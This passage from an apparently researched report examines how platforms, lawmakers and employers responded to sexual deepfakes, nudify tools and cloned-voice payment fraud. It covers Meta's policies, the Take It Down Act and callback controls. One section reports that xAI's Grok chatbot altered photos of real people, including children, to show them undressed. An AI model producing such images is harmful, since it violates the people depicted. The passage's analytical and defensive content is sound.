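Meta also prohibited "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" on Facebook and Instagram under its bullying policy. In 2024 the Oversight Board, a panel Meta created to review its moderation decisions, examined two explicit AI images to see how the rule worked (*Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures*, 2024).

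The first image, on Instagram, resembled an Indian public figure. A user reported it as pornography, and Meta's system closed the report automatically because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours. The system also closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case, which Meta (2024) announced on 16 April.

The other image, on Facebook, resembled an American public figure, and Meta's software removed it without waiting for a complaint. Somebody had posted the same picture earlier, a specialist team had judged it a violation, and Meta had added it to a bank of known images that its software deletes automatically. Meta told the Board that it had relied on news reports in deciding to bank the American image, and that there had been none about the Indian one. News coverage had also led X to act on the images of Swift.

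The rule was hard to find. The RATI Foundation, an Indian charity that helps victims get such images removed from Meta's sites, told the Board that it had never heard of the rule. In its decision, published on 25 July 2024, the Board recommended moving the rule to the policy on adult sexual exploitation, replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a broader term, and treating evidence that an image is AI-generated as a sign that the person depicted had not consented.

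In October 2025, between 14 and 15 months after the Board's recommendations, Meta added AI-generated images to its rule on nonconsensual intimate imagery. In a later decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, the Board classed this as a reframing of its advice. Almost two years after the recommendations, Meta had not replaced either word and did not treat AI generation as a sign of missing consent. The fast decisions of 2018 applied a rule to a new case. Meta took several times as long to rewrite a rule that moderators worldwide already followed, even though it had a draft to work from.

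In the later case, an Instagram user posted a video in September 2025 of a woman adjusting her dress with her underwear visible. Two people reported it, and one told the Oversight Board that it was an AI impersonation of a friend. No human at Meta reviewed the reports. When the Board raised the case, Meta's specialists left the video up for adults because they had no indication that the woman was real. Meta said that a report from her would have settled the matter, but according to her friend, she had already closed her account.

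Platforms still word their definitions of NCII differently. Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on seven platforms between February and May 2026. Meta, Reddit and TikTok included AI-generated images in their definitions, while X still referred to pictures that "were taken or appear to be taken" without consent, which fits a realistic fake only loosely.

### Advertisements for nudify apps

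Meta's rules forbid offering nudify services, but its advertising system kept promoting them. In June 2025 Meta announced new technology to detect such ads and sued the company behind one network of nudifiers. More than a year later, Indicator counted at least 11,336 ads for nudify sites that had run on Meta's platforms since February 2026. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and took no action on the other 1,616.

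Meta removed a seemingly respectable share of the advertisements, but only after they had reached millions of people. The removal rate also leaves out any advertisements that Meta blocked before they ran, so it doesn't measure the share of all attempts that Meta caught. It is more telling that 5,909 of the advertisements, just over half, promoted sites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta, because checking new advertisements against a list of known offenders is much easier than recognising a disguised one.

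Meta told Indicator that criminals were adapting their tactics to get around its checks. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, argues that screening ads before publication would cost Meta revenue. The audit can't establish Meta's motive, but adaptation is a weak explanation for advertisers who had not changed their names.

Websites that host AI models have also offered models for making deepfakes of particular people, though their terms ostensibly prohibited such content. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) identified almost 35,000 of these models, mostly on a site called Civitai. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women.

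### Search engines and app stores

Search engines changed what they showed more than what they prohibited. In July 2024 Google announced that it would rank explicit fakes lower in searches for a person's name. Harlan and colleagues found that Google's written policy on intimate images dated from 2023 and did not mention AI, though people could report such images. They also cite a 2025 study in which searches for "deepnude", "nudify" and "undress app" on Google, Yahoo and Bing each returned a tool for making fake nudes within the first 20 results.

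Apple and Google both prohibit nudify apps in their stores and block searches for the most obvious words. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls. It searched for 14 terms, such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor", and tested the first 15 apps from each search on pictures of fictional women. The accounts could get 135 apps that would undress the women or put them into explicit videos, and parental controls did not prevent this. The apps had a combined 5.5 billion downloads, but many people presumably wanted a photo editor and never used it this way.

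Apple added a ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" to its guidelines in October 2026, three days after the researchers asked it for comment and more than eight years after Reddit's rule. *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports that Apple had removed several nudify apps that July, following legal action. Indicator says that the two companies removed 43 face-swap apps after it alerted them. This follows the pattern of Discord and Twitter in 2018, when platforms acted within hours or days of an outsider's question on a problem that their own checks had missed or ignored.

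### Scale, detection and wrongful removal

The most obvious difficulty platforms have with these images is volume. Meta told the Oversight Board that its system can close any report, except one about child sexual abuse, if software does not rate a violation as highly likely and no one reviews the report within 48 hours. The Board accepted that moderation on this scale needs automation but worried about closing reports of such harmful images this way. X's handling of copyright notices weakens volume as an excuse. It received more than 150,000 in 2021, and in the 2024 test it dealt with all 25 notices within about a day.

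Sexual deepfakes and the apps that make them are hard to detect. Matching software catches only copies of pictures that somebody has already identified. StopNCII, a voluntary service, lets victims register a digital fingerprint of an image so that participating platforms can block it, but an edited version may get through, and AI can produce a new fake in minutes. Some developers also deceive app reviewers. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that looked like innocent tools and revealed their deepfake functions only after installation. Apple removed 19 apps from that network, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

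The platforms' strongest argument is the risk of wrongful removal. X allows consensual adult content, and a picture alone rarely shows whether the person in it agreed. Meta says it cannot verify third parties who claim to speak for the person depicted, and that false claims could lead it to remove content that consenting adults had chosen to share. The Oversight Board has criticised Meta for removing permitted nudity, including breast cancer information. In 2024 the Board considered asking Meta to presume that all intimate imagery was nonconsensual, but decided that this would remove too much legitimate content and was not yet practical with Meta's automated tools.

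Under a narrower proposal from Harlan and colleagues, a platform would take an image down as soon as a person attests that it shows her without her consent, then check the claim and restore the image if the claim fails. The Board's objection is weaker here because the platform acts only after a complaint. But the proposal depends on a proper appeal process, and malicious complaints would still keep lawful pictures offline while the platform checked.

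The X audit provides evidence for both sides. X removed 25 images in response to copyright claims that the researchers filed in the names of nonexistent women, with randomly generated addresses. It evidently accepted the risk of a wrongful removal when federal law backed the request. The audit also showed that a person could get someone else's picture taken down by inventing little more than a name and address.

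## Laws that force platforms to act on sexual deepfakes

In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request or risk a fine. This gives such requests the kind of legal backing that copyright notices already had. President Trump signed the Act on 19 May 2025, and the platforms' duties began a year later, more than eight years after the first platforms voluntarily banned sexual deepfakes.

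### Eight years to a federal duty

The platforms' duties began 3,081 days after Motherboard's article of 11 December 2017. The bill was before Congress for only a small part of that time.

| Step | Date | Days since 11 December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Senators introduce the first version | 18 June 2024 | 2,381 |
| Senate passes it | 3 December 2024 | 2,549 |
| Senators reintroduce it in the new Congress | 16 January 2025 | 2,593 |
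| Senate passes it again | 13 February 2025 | 2,621 |
| House passes it | 28 April 2025 | 2,695 |
| President signs; criminal provisions take effect | 19 May 2025 | 2,716 |
| Platforms' duties begin | 19 May 2026 | 3,081 |

Of the total delay, 77% came before the first version of the bill. The bill became law 335 days after that version (11%), and platforms then had a year to prepare (12%). Passing the bill faster would therefore have made little difference unless somebody had also written it sooner.

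By 2023, 48 states had passed some kind of law against sharing intimate images without consent, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In 2022 Congress gave victims a right to sue, but left it unclear whether that covered deepfakes. Other federal bills failed, including the SHIELD Act in 2023 and the DEFIANCE Act in 2024. If the legislative process is counted from September 2023, the date Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro give for the SHIELD Act, about two-thirds of the delay still came before it.

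The first version of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, *S. 4569* (2024), came less than five months after sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on X and about eight months after the Westfield case. This timing is consistent with the idea that a highly publicized incident pushes legislators to act, but it doesn't establish which incident did, or whether cheap nudify apps would have led to a bill anyway.

Hardly anyone in Congress opposed the Take It Down Act once it was introduced. More than 120 organisations and technology platforms supported it, and the House passed it 409 to 2, according to Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025). The delay came mostly from a change of Congress. The Senate passed the first version in December 2024, but the bill was still "held at the desk" in the House when that Congress ended. The sponsors had to reintroduce it in January, so it took 72 days to get the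 bill back to the stage it had already reached.

### Was Congress slow?

The study *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* gives three examples of federal AI provisions that took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment. The Take It Down Act took less time than all three.

| Provision | Days from proposal to enactment |
|---|---|
| Weather-service research fellowships | 664 |
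| AI training for federal purchasing staff | 445 |
| Changes to anti-trafficking systems | 435 |
| Take It Down Act, from its first version | 335 |
| Take It Down Act, from its reintroduction | 123 |

This comparison is weak evidence that Congress hurried. The study's examples were selected to illustrate long delays, and it reports no median, so 335 days could be ordinary for an enacted provision. A research fellowship can also be delayed without much harm.

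The last two rows show how much the start date matters. AGORA, the archive of AI laws and policies from which the study drew its documents, lists the June 2024 bill as a separate item that is now defunct. Congress took four months if the count starts with the version that became law. Sponsors commonly reintroduce bills that die at the end of a Congress, so a study that treats each version as new will make the legislature look faster than it was. Bills that never pass drop out of the comparison, just as schools without a rule drop out of a naive average.

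### What the Act requires

The Act has two parts. The criminal part, in force since the day the Act was signed, makes it an offence to publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers "digital forgeries" as well as real pictures. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). In the text the Senate passed, a forgery counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture, so crude fakes may not be covered.

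The second part applies to websites and apps that mainly host what their users post, and to those whose regular business includes publishing nonconsensual intimate images. It leaves out email, broadband providers and sites that mostly choose their own content. Each covered platform must offer a way to request removal and explain it in plain language. A valid request contains:

- the signature of the person shown, or of someone authorised to act for them
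- enough information to find the image
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is nonconsensual
- contact details

The list does not include an official identity document, which X's form asked for in 2024. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. By the same deadline, it must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. X had left such copies up even when it accepted a copyright claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, enforces these duties with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

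The removal duty might not cover deepfakes. The criminal part of the Act lists "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal part mentions only the first. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could infer that Congress meant to leave fakes out of the removal duty. But the Act also defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which would include fakes in the duty. The second reading seems stronger, since the Act's sponsors were concerned with deepfakes and the FTC (2026) has told platforms that the duty applies to images "real or fake". A platform could still challenge a fine in court by arguing that the duty excludes deepfakes.

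Other limits matter more to victims in schools. The Act does not define "publish", so a court could decide that sending a picture to one person in a private message doesn't count. Many fake nudes of classmates are shared that way. The duty to remove identical copies also does not cover an edited version or a new fake of the same person. The FTC recommends digital fingerprints like those StopNCII uses, but what counts as "reasonable efforts" remains unclear, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

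### Which platforms were ready

On 11 May 2026, eight days before the deadline, the FTC reminded 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Discord, Meta, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok and X, of their duties. For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator checked the reporting forms of 16 services three times between 12 and 19 May. It found a way to report a sexual deepfake on every service except Apple's App Store.

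On paper, that is a good result and much better than schools managed without a deadline, but the forms varied a lot. Bluesky filed deepfakes under "adult content", Snap's app had no option that mentioned them, and Tumblr's form referred to the Act but not to fakes. Indicator found no form for people without an account on five of the 16 services, though two of those five said they would open one on the day of the deadline. According to FTC guidance, the Act also protects people without accounts, which makes sense because people often learn about fakes of themselves from somebody else.

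Meta told Indicator that it had been complying for several months, while others evidently finished at the last minute, so the year of preparation was probably longer than some companies needed. The Act requires platforms to provide a form, meet a deadline and search for copies, and X already had all the systems for a similar process under copyright law. Smaller sites had more reason to need the full year.

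Providing a reporting form is easier than acting on reports, and X already had a form when it failed the 2024 test. By May 2026, its app had a new option for reporting content under the Act. Repeating the test with that option would show whether the law changed how X handles reports.

### Enforcement since May 2026

On the day the duties began, the FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools, saying that they appeared to provide no way to request removal. The FTC gave each company 48 hours to respond with a plan to comply, but the letters were not formal findings that the companies had broken the law. The FTC did not name the companies.

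The FTC's complaint was a quick first response, but it fit the problem poorly because the Act forbids publishing fake nudes and does not forbid offering a tool that makes them. A nudify site could therefore answer the complaint by adding a removal form and keep operating. Its customers also tend to share the pictures elsewhere, and a removal request to the nudify site does not take down those copies.

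Prosecutors got results sooner, but the criminal provisions had taken effect a year before the platforms' duties. By June the Justice Department had secured one conviction and announced two arrests under those provisions, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2026).

The FTC does not appear to have fined or sued a platform under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In late September it was still asking the public for complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Federal investigations often take longer than six months, so the lack of a case is weak evidence of whether platforms comply. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* warns that the Act's vague requirements let companies do only the minimum needed to avoid FTC action.

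Counts of requests would be better evidence. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to publish how many notices they receive under the Act and what share they accept or reject as invalid. Platforms already publish these figures for copyright, but none seem to be available yet for the Act. Until they are, we can measure to the day how long the formal rule took, but we know only that it took longer for the rule to take effect in practice.

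### Deepfake forums after the vote

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested whether the Act discouraged people from sharing sexual deepfakes. They treated the House vote of 28 April 2025 and the closure of MrDeepFakes a week later as a single shock. The site said it closed because a service provider had withdrawn, and one press report linked this to the vote. If the link is real, the bill influenced one of the site's suppliers before it became law.

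Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied sexual deepfakes on the message board 4chan and two large pornography sites, which they did not name. The data cover 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025. For each site, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the site's other kinds of pornography that matched its deepfake posting before the shock. They used this mix to estimate how much deepfake posting there would have been without the shock.

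Posting stayed at or above that estimate on all three sites, and requests for new deepfakes rose. On one of the unnamed sites, the increase began before the vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the sites were removing material. They conclude that closing a large hub mostly moved activity elsewhere.

The evidence is convincing about MrDeepFakes but weaker about the law. The data end almost eight months before platforms had to comply with the 48-hour removal rule, so the study can't test it. The comparison may also hide some deterrence, because AI tools were getting better and cheaper throughout 2025, which would have increased deepfakes faster than other pornography with or without a new law. But a large deterrent effect would have been hard to miss in the last four months of the data, when the criminal provisions were in force.

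### The risk of wrongful removal

Opponents of the Act argue that it encourages platforms to remove lawful pictures. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned while the bill was in Congress that it threatened free expression, privacy and due process. Riana Pfefferkorn, who studied deepfakes in schools, told Indicator that the Act creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic through its short deadline, large fines and immunity for mistakes.

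A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that keeping a post online is worth one dollar to a platform, and that ignoring a genuine request costs the full $53,088 if the FTC finds out. Removal is the cheaper choice whenever

chance the request is genuine × chance the FTC finds out × $53,088 > $1

Even if the FTC caught only one failure to remove in a thousand, a platform would still save money on average by removing any picture with more than a 1.9% chance of being nonconsensual. The platform faces almost no legal liability for wrongful removal, because the Act protects it when it removes a lawful image in good faith. The Act also doesn't require the platform to hear from the person who posted the picture. Harlan and colleagues proposed removing the image first, then checking the claim and restoring the image if the claim failed. Congress required the removal but not the check or the restoration.

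Pfefferkorn worries most about trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech the administration dislikes. Trump gave some support to her worry about political speech when he told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". She also expects uneven enforcement, with few consequences for companies close to the administration, particularly X.

*The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bond, 2025), a memo to House members by a former Justice Department official, argues that the Act's removal rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, the test a speech restriction must usually pass in American courts. The Act's text gives this argument some support. The rule covers only intimate images of identifiable people, each request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, and platforms are immune for removing content only where the facts make unlawful publication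 "apparent". A platform is also liable only if it fails to "reasonably comply", so an honest refusal of a doubtful request may be safe.

The objection makes a strong case about incentives, but there is little evidence for it so far. False copyright claims already get posts removed from X, and a false claim under the new Act should be about as easy to make. For most lawful posts, a short time offline does much less harm than a fake nude does to the person in it. That is a good reason to make the first decision quickly, but not to deny the poster an appeal afterwards. If platforms published the share of removal requests they reject, a share close to zero would suggest that Pfefferkorn is right.

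### The Grok images

At the end of 2025, users found that Grok, the chatbot on X made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or otherwise undressed. According to Techdirt, Musk joined in by asking Grok to put his head on a picture of a man in a bikini, and called the result "perfect". As more reporters pointed out that users were doing this to children, Musk said that anyone who used Grok that way would "suffer consequences".

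The episode happened during the compliance year, more than four months before the Act required X to remove any images. An earlier deadline would have helped only in part, because a picture of somebody in a bikini may well not count as an intimate image under a law written for nudity and sexual acts. Notice and removal is also designed for images that users make and platforms merely host. Here the company's own product made and posted the picture, and could make another before anybody had reported the first.

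Musk's statement put the responsibility on users, and police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make child abuse material, in some cases after X reported them. In July 2026 xAI sued a user over such images while people who appear in them were suing xAI. Courts have not yet settled who is liable. American law protects platforms from many claims over what their users post, but it is harder for a company to argue that its chatbot's output is someone else's content.

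Techdirt attributes Musk's change of tone to press attention, especially to the images of children. Outside questions had prompted other platforms to act too. But Techdirt is a severe critic of Musk, and the order of events doesn't rule out pressure from regulators or fear of being blocked. It does suggest that complaints from the people in the pictures were not enough, since Musk was still treating the trend as a joke when those complaints were already circulating.

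Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 was better suited to this problem because it requires platforms to assess in advance how likely users are to encounter illegal content, and to reduce the risk. The regulator, Ofcom, announced its enforcement programme on 3 March 2025 and required many sites to produce a risk assessment by 16 March, nine months before the Grok images and about 14 months before the American duties began. Unlike a removal form, a duty to assess risk can apply to a chatbot before anyone misuses it. The duty still depends on the criminal law, because it covers only illegal content. Ofcom has also demanded information from 4chan and one of the other forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied.

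### Bans on nudify tools

Some governments have moved from regulating the images to regulating the tools that make them. The European Union has combined a ban on nudify apps with delays to other parts of its AI Act, according to coverage in The Verge cited in *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make these images. The harm from nudify apps is easy to describe and almost no one defends it, so a ban could advance while companies got more time to comply with the broader rules for high-risk systems.

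In the United States, Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as a violation of free speech. Techdirt has no sympathy for xAI or the apps, but it thinks the company is probably right about the law, which it calls far too broad. The Tech Transparency Project found undressing apps with searches such as "AI photo editor", and a rule against any software that can undress people in images could restrict a lot of lawful image editing. A ban limited to tools designed or advertised for that purpose would be easier to defend in court but would miss a general chatbot like Grok.

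Some companies acted before any ban applied to them. The model-hosting site Civitai announced the removal of content depicting real people. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that AI companies and service providers began adjusting their policies as the signing of the Take It Down Act approached, and that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream payment processors dropped it. Payment firms can cut off a site without a court order or a 48-hour deadline, and their pressure came about a year before the FTC could fine anyone.

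## Employers and payment fraud with cloned voices

Before the first known theft using a cloned voice, many employers already had a rule that would stop one, which they had adopted against fraudulent emails. By January 2020, ten months after that theft, about two-thirds of the companies in an American survey confirmed transfers by phoning the payee on a number from their own records. Judged by when they adopted a formal rule, employers therefore look much quicker than schools or legislators. The two best-known thefts suggest that following the rule is harder than adopting it, especially when a familiar voice urgently asks for money.

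### From one phone call to a fake meeting

In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within an hour, and he did. He had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The thieves called again to say the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time later that day to ask for another payment. He refused because the reimbursement had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number.

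The sum is reliable, because the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, paid the whole claim. The use of AI is less certain, because it rests on the judgement of the insurer's fraud expert, Rüdiger Kirsch, who tried commercial software on his own voice and thought the copy sounded real. Investigators identified no suspects, and a gifted mimic might have done the same. Europol, the European police agency, thought that earlier cases might have gone unreported, but March 2019 is still the best available emergence date. The first documented case dates from then, and Kirsch's experiment suggests that ordinary criminals could get the tools by that time. Other employers could not learn from the case for about five months. The Next Web's *Fraudsters deepfake CEO's voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2019) appeared on 2 September.

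The focusing event came almost five years later. An employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the British office. He suspected phishing. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, he put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes. He made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, Dezeen reported, for a total of HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). The fraud came to light when he checked with head office, which Fortune (2024) reported was a week after the first contact.

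Hong Kong police received a report of the fraud on 29 January 2024 and described the case to the press the following Sunday without naming the company, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). Police said they had never seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme, the South China Morning Post reported. Arup identified itself as the company on 17 May, 109 days after the police report.

### Four controls and one payment

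Companies use four main controls against this kind of fraud. In a callback check, staff confirm a request by calling a number already on file. Two-person approval prevents anyone from releasing a payment alone. A limit on urgent payments delays large or unusual transfers, however pressing the request. A passphrase is a word that two people agree on in advance and that a caller must give. The table applies each control to the energy firm's €220,000 case.

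| Control | What would have happened in March 2019 | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Callback check | The chief executive hangs up and rings his boss, who knows nothing about a payment | He rings a number that the caller gave him |
| Two-person approval | A colleague has to release the money and asks what it is for | The colleague takes the chief executive's word for it |
| Limit on urgent payments | The transfer waits until the next day, which leaves time to ask the real boss | The thieves keep up the deception, or split the sum into small payments |
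| Agreed passphrase | The caller cannot give the word | Thieves have read it in an email, or the chief executive is too polite to ask |

The callback is the strongest of the four because it doesn't depend on anyone detecting a fake voice. Even a perfect clone fails if the employee hangs up and dials the real person. A passphrase has the same advantage, because copying someone's voice doesn't reveal the passphrase.

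Two-person approval would have given less protection here than it appears to, because the thieves had fooled the most senior person in the British firm, whose signature would normally reassure everyone else. A second approver helps only by checking something the first did not. In one case in the Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026), a scammer took over a supplier's mailbox and sent a company false invoices, which went through "with all approval steps". The association, which represents corporate treasury and finance staff, has surveyed American companies on payment fraud every year since 2005.

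A waiting period only gives time for some other check. The energy firm's chief executive was suspicious by the end of the same day, but partly because of a promised reimbursement, which the thieves would have had no reason to invent if he had not yet paid. At Arup the deception lasted about a week, so holding each transfer for a day might have saved only the later ones. In effect, a callback ended the deception, but only after the money had gone.

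### Rules written for email

These controls mostly come from the fight against business email compromise, in which criminals pose by email as an executive or a supplier and ask for money. The usual remedy was to confirm the request by phone. In May 2021 the Atlanta Fed (2021), part of the American central bank, recommended the voice call as a "19th-century invention" that adds friction at the right moment. That advice was sound, but an employee could easily remember it as "if you doubt an email, make sure you hear the person's voice". The Arup employee did suspect the email, as most fraud training teaches, but a second channel reassured him. The thieves controlled that channel too and supplied the voices on it.

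Whether an old rule covers a cloned voice depends on what triggers the rule. A ban on making payments based on an email leaves it unclear what staff should do about a phone call. One company told the Association for Financial Professionals for its 2020 survey that before any new payment it required a supplier document, a bank document, a call to a known phone number and two further layers of review. Any new payment triggers that rule, however the request arrives, so the rule needed no change when cloned voices appeared. A company with an email-only rule can fix it by adding a sentence that requires staff to verify requests through a second channel they open themselves.

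Surveys also measure a slightly different callback from the one that would have saved the energy firm, which was a call to the boss. The association asks whether companies call an authorised contact "at the payee organization", which in March 2019 meant the Hungarian supplier. A genuine supplier with a number on file could have said that the bank account was not its own, but a new supplier has no number on file, and thieves who invent a supplier can also answer its phone. A company can have a strict rule about calling suppliers and no rule about calling the boss who appears to have ordered a payment.

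Most large companies would need only a small change to the wording of their rules, and the larger problem is getting staff to follow them. In the Association for Financial Professionals' *2025 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2025), one respondent described accounts staff who "did not follow internal controls" when they changed a payee's bank details after a fake email. The money went to fraudsters and came back from China several weeks later. In the 2026 survey, another company's staff did make a confirming call, but to the number in the fraudster's own email. The company avoided the first loss only because its system failed to update the bank details. The Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 Payments Fraud Trends* (2026) concludes from such cases that fraudsters exploit familiar processes and small breakdowns in verification.

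These are anecdotes that the association chose to publish, and none involved a cloned voice. The Arup case can't settle the question either, because the press coverage doesn't make clear whether the firm lacked a callback rule or the employee broke one.

### What share of employers have the controls

The best evidence on timing comes from comparing the Association for Financial Professionals' surveys of January 2020 and January 2026. The first, published as the *2020 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2020), drew 548 responses, and the second drew 465.

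| Control against email fraud | January 2020 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training on fraudulent emails | 80% | 96% |
| Policy for verifying changes to invoices and bank details | 70% | 96% |
| Callback to the payee on a number from official records | 65% | 94% |
| Ban on payments started by email or similar messages | 61% | 91% |
| Senior sign-off above a set amount | Not listed | 94% |
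| Passcode known only to the two parties | Not listed | 42% |

The 2020 survey came only four months after the energy firm's case became public, so few of those callback rules could have been a response to it. If we count any rule that works against a cloned voice, regardless of its original purpose, about two-thirds of these companies had no lag.

The remaining companies were slow to adopt controls. The share without a callback rule fell from 35% to 6% in six years, which means about 2.4% of those still without one adopted it each month. The other three controls with figures for both years give monthly rates between 2% and 3%. Employers are supposed to be able to change their rules within a day, but these rates are close to the 1.9% a month at which school districts added AI to their academic integrity rules. The comparison is a little unfair to employers, because the quickest had acted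 before the count began. It is also approximate, because the survey questions were reworded and different companies answered.

Written rules seem to have spread less than the practices. *Advanced Fraud Prevention Tactics* (Zikmund, 2025) cites the association's 2024 survey, in which fewer than 60% of organisations had completed written policies and procedures against email fraud and 49% had finished testing them. In the 2020 survey, 59% had a fraud policy of some kind, but a quarter of those never tested it, leaving about 44% with a tested policy. The questions differ, so the similar figures do not prove that nothing changed. But many companies evidently report making callbacks without having completed written policies requiring them. Schools tended to have the opposite problem, with written rules that teachers and pupils had not absorbed.

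None of these figures is the share of employers that changed their procedures because of cloned voices, and the published highlights of the 2026 survey do not include that number. The training in the table is about email, so it does not show how many employees have practised refusing a video call from the chief financial officer. Polls by companies that sell deepfake detection can show that executives are worried, but they are no substitute, because respondents can seldom verify that a caller's voice was synthetic and the sponsor has an interest in a high answer.

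It is also hard to show that the controls work. Respondents rated the callback the most effective, and 63% called it very effective, but that is an opinion. *AFP Survey Finds Business Email Compromise Cases Down, But Caution Urged* (Kahn, 2022) reports that the association credited better training and procedures for a fall in the share of organisations that encountered email fraud, from 76% in 2020 to 68% in 2021. By 2025 the figure was 74%, although nearly all respondents now had the controls. Losses would be a better test, because this measure includes failed attempts, which a callback does not prevent.

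### Why this lag is hard to measure

Xiao and colleagues could date university policies from public web pages. No equivalent archive exists for companies' payment procedures, which are private and would help thieves if published. Researchers have to rely on what finance staff remember and choose to disclose.

Victims also stay silent. Euler Hermes never named the energy firm to The Wall Street Journal, and Arup might have stayed anonymous too if it had not confirmed the reports. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online crime in 2025, over seven times the amount they reported to the FBI, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

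Even the losses that victims report are seldom attributed to AI. The FBI published the first official American total for AI-related losses in its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) on 6 April 2026, seven years after the call to the energy firm. The report was the first in the series in 25 years to have a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*.

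| FBI complaints, 2025 | Number | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million |
| All business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| Business email compromise that mentions AI | 135 | $30.3 million |

On these figures, AI played a part in about 0.5% of email fraud complaints and 1% of the losses. The true share is probably higher, because the FBI applies the label only when the complaint mentions AI, and a finance clerk who mistook a clone for the real chief executive may never find out. The average loss in the 135 complaints was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for email fraud in general, perhaps because companies investigate large thefts more thoroughly and learn more about how they happened. The total is also small enough for one case to distort it, since Arup's loss alone was 85% as large.

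The same label can overcount because it covers any complaint that mentions AI. A victim who fell for a fake "AI trading" scheme might be included even if the criminals used no AI. Investment scams make up $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI also does not separate cloned voices from chatbot-written emails in the 135 complaints.

The Consumer Federation estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. It seems to have applied the same multiplier to every category. That accounts for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without realising that AI was involved.

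Banks' reports may eventually provide a better data series. On 13 November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, published an alert on deepfakes and asked banks to include a standard key term in any suspicious activity report that involved one. FinCEN had seen an increase in such reports since 2023. The alert (FinCEN, 2024) mostly described forged identity documents and only briefly mentioned criminals who impersonate executives. It came 289 days after the Hong Kong police report and 68 months after the 2019 call. New York's financial regulator had also recently issued guidance on AI-enabled fraud, according to Arnold & Porter's *FinCEN Issues Alert on the Dangers of Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes* (2024). Neither document was addressed to ordinary employers, but a federal information sheet on deepfake threats to organisations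 was. It appeared in September 2023, four months before Arup lost its money.

### Do companies act faster because they bear the loss?

A platform that ignores a fake nude loses little, while a company that pays a thief loses its own money. That gives employers a strong reason to act quickly, and the arithmetic supports it. Suppose a callback costs $10 of staff time. It pays for itself whenever

chance that the request is fraudulent × average loss > $10

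If a payment fraud costs $123,000, the FBI's average for email fraud, a $10 defence is worth using when the chance of fraud is above about one in 12,300.

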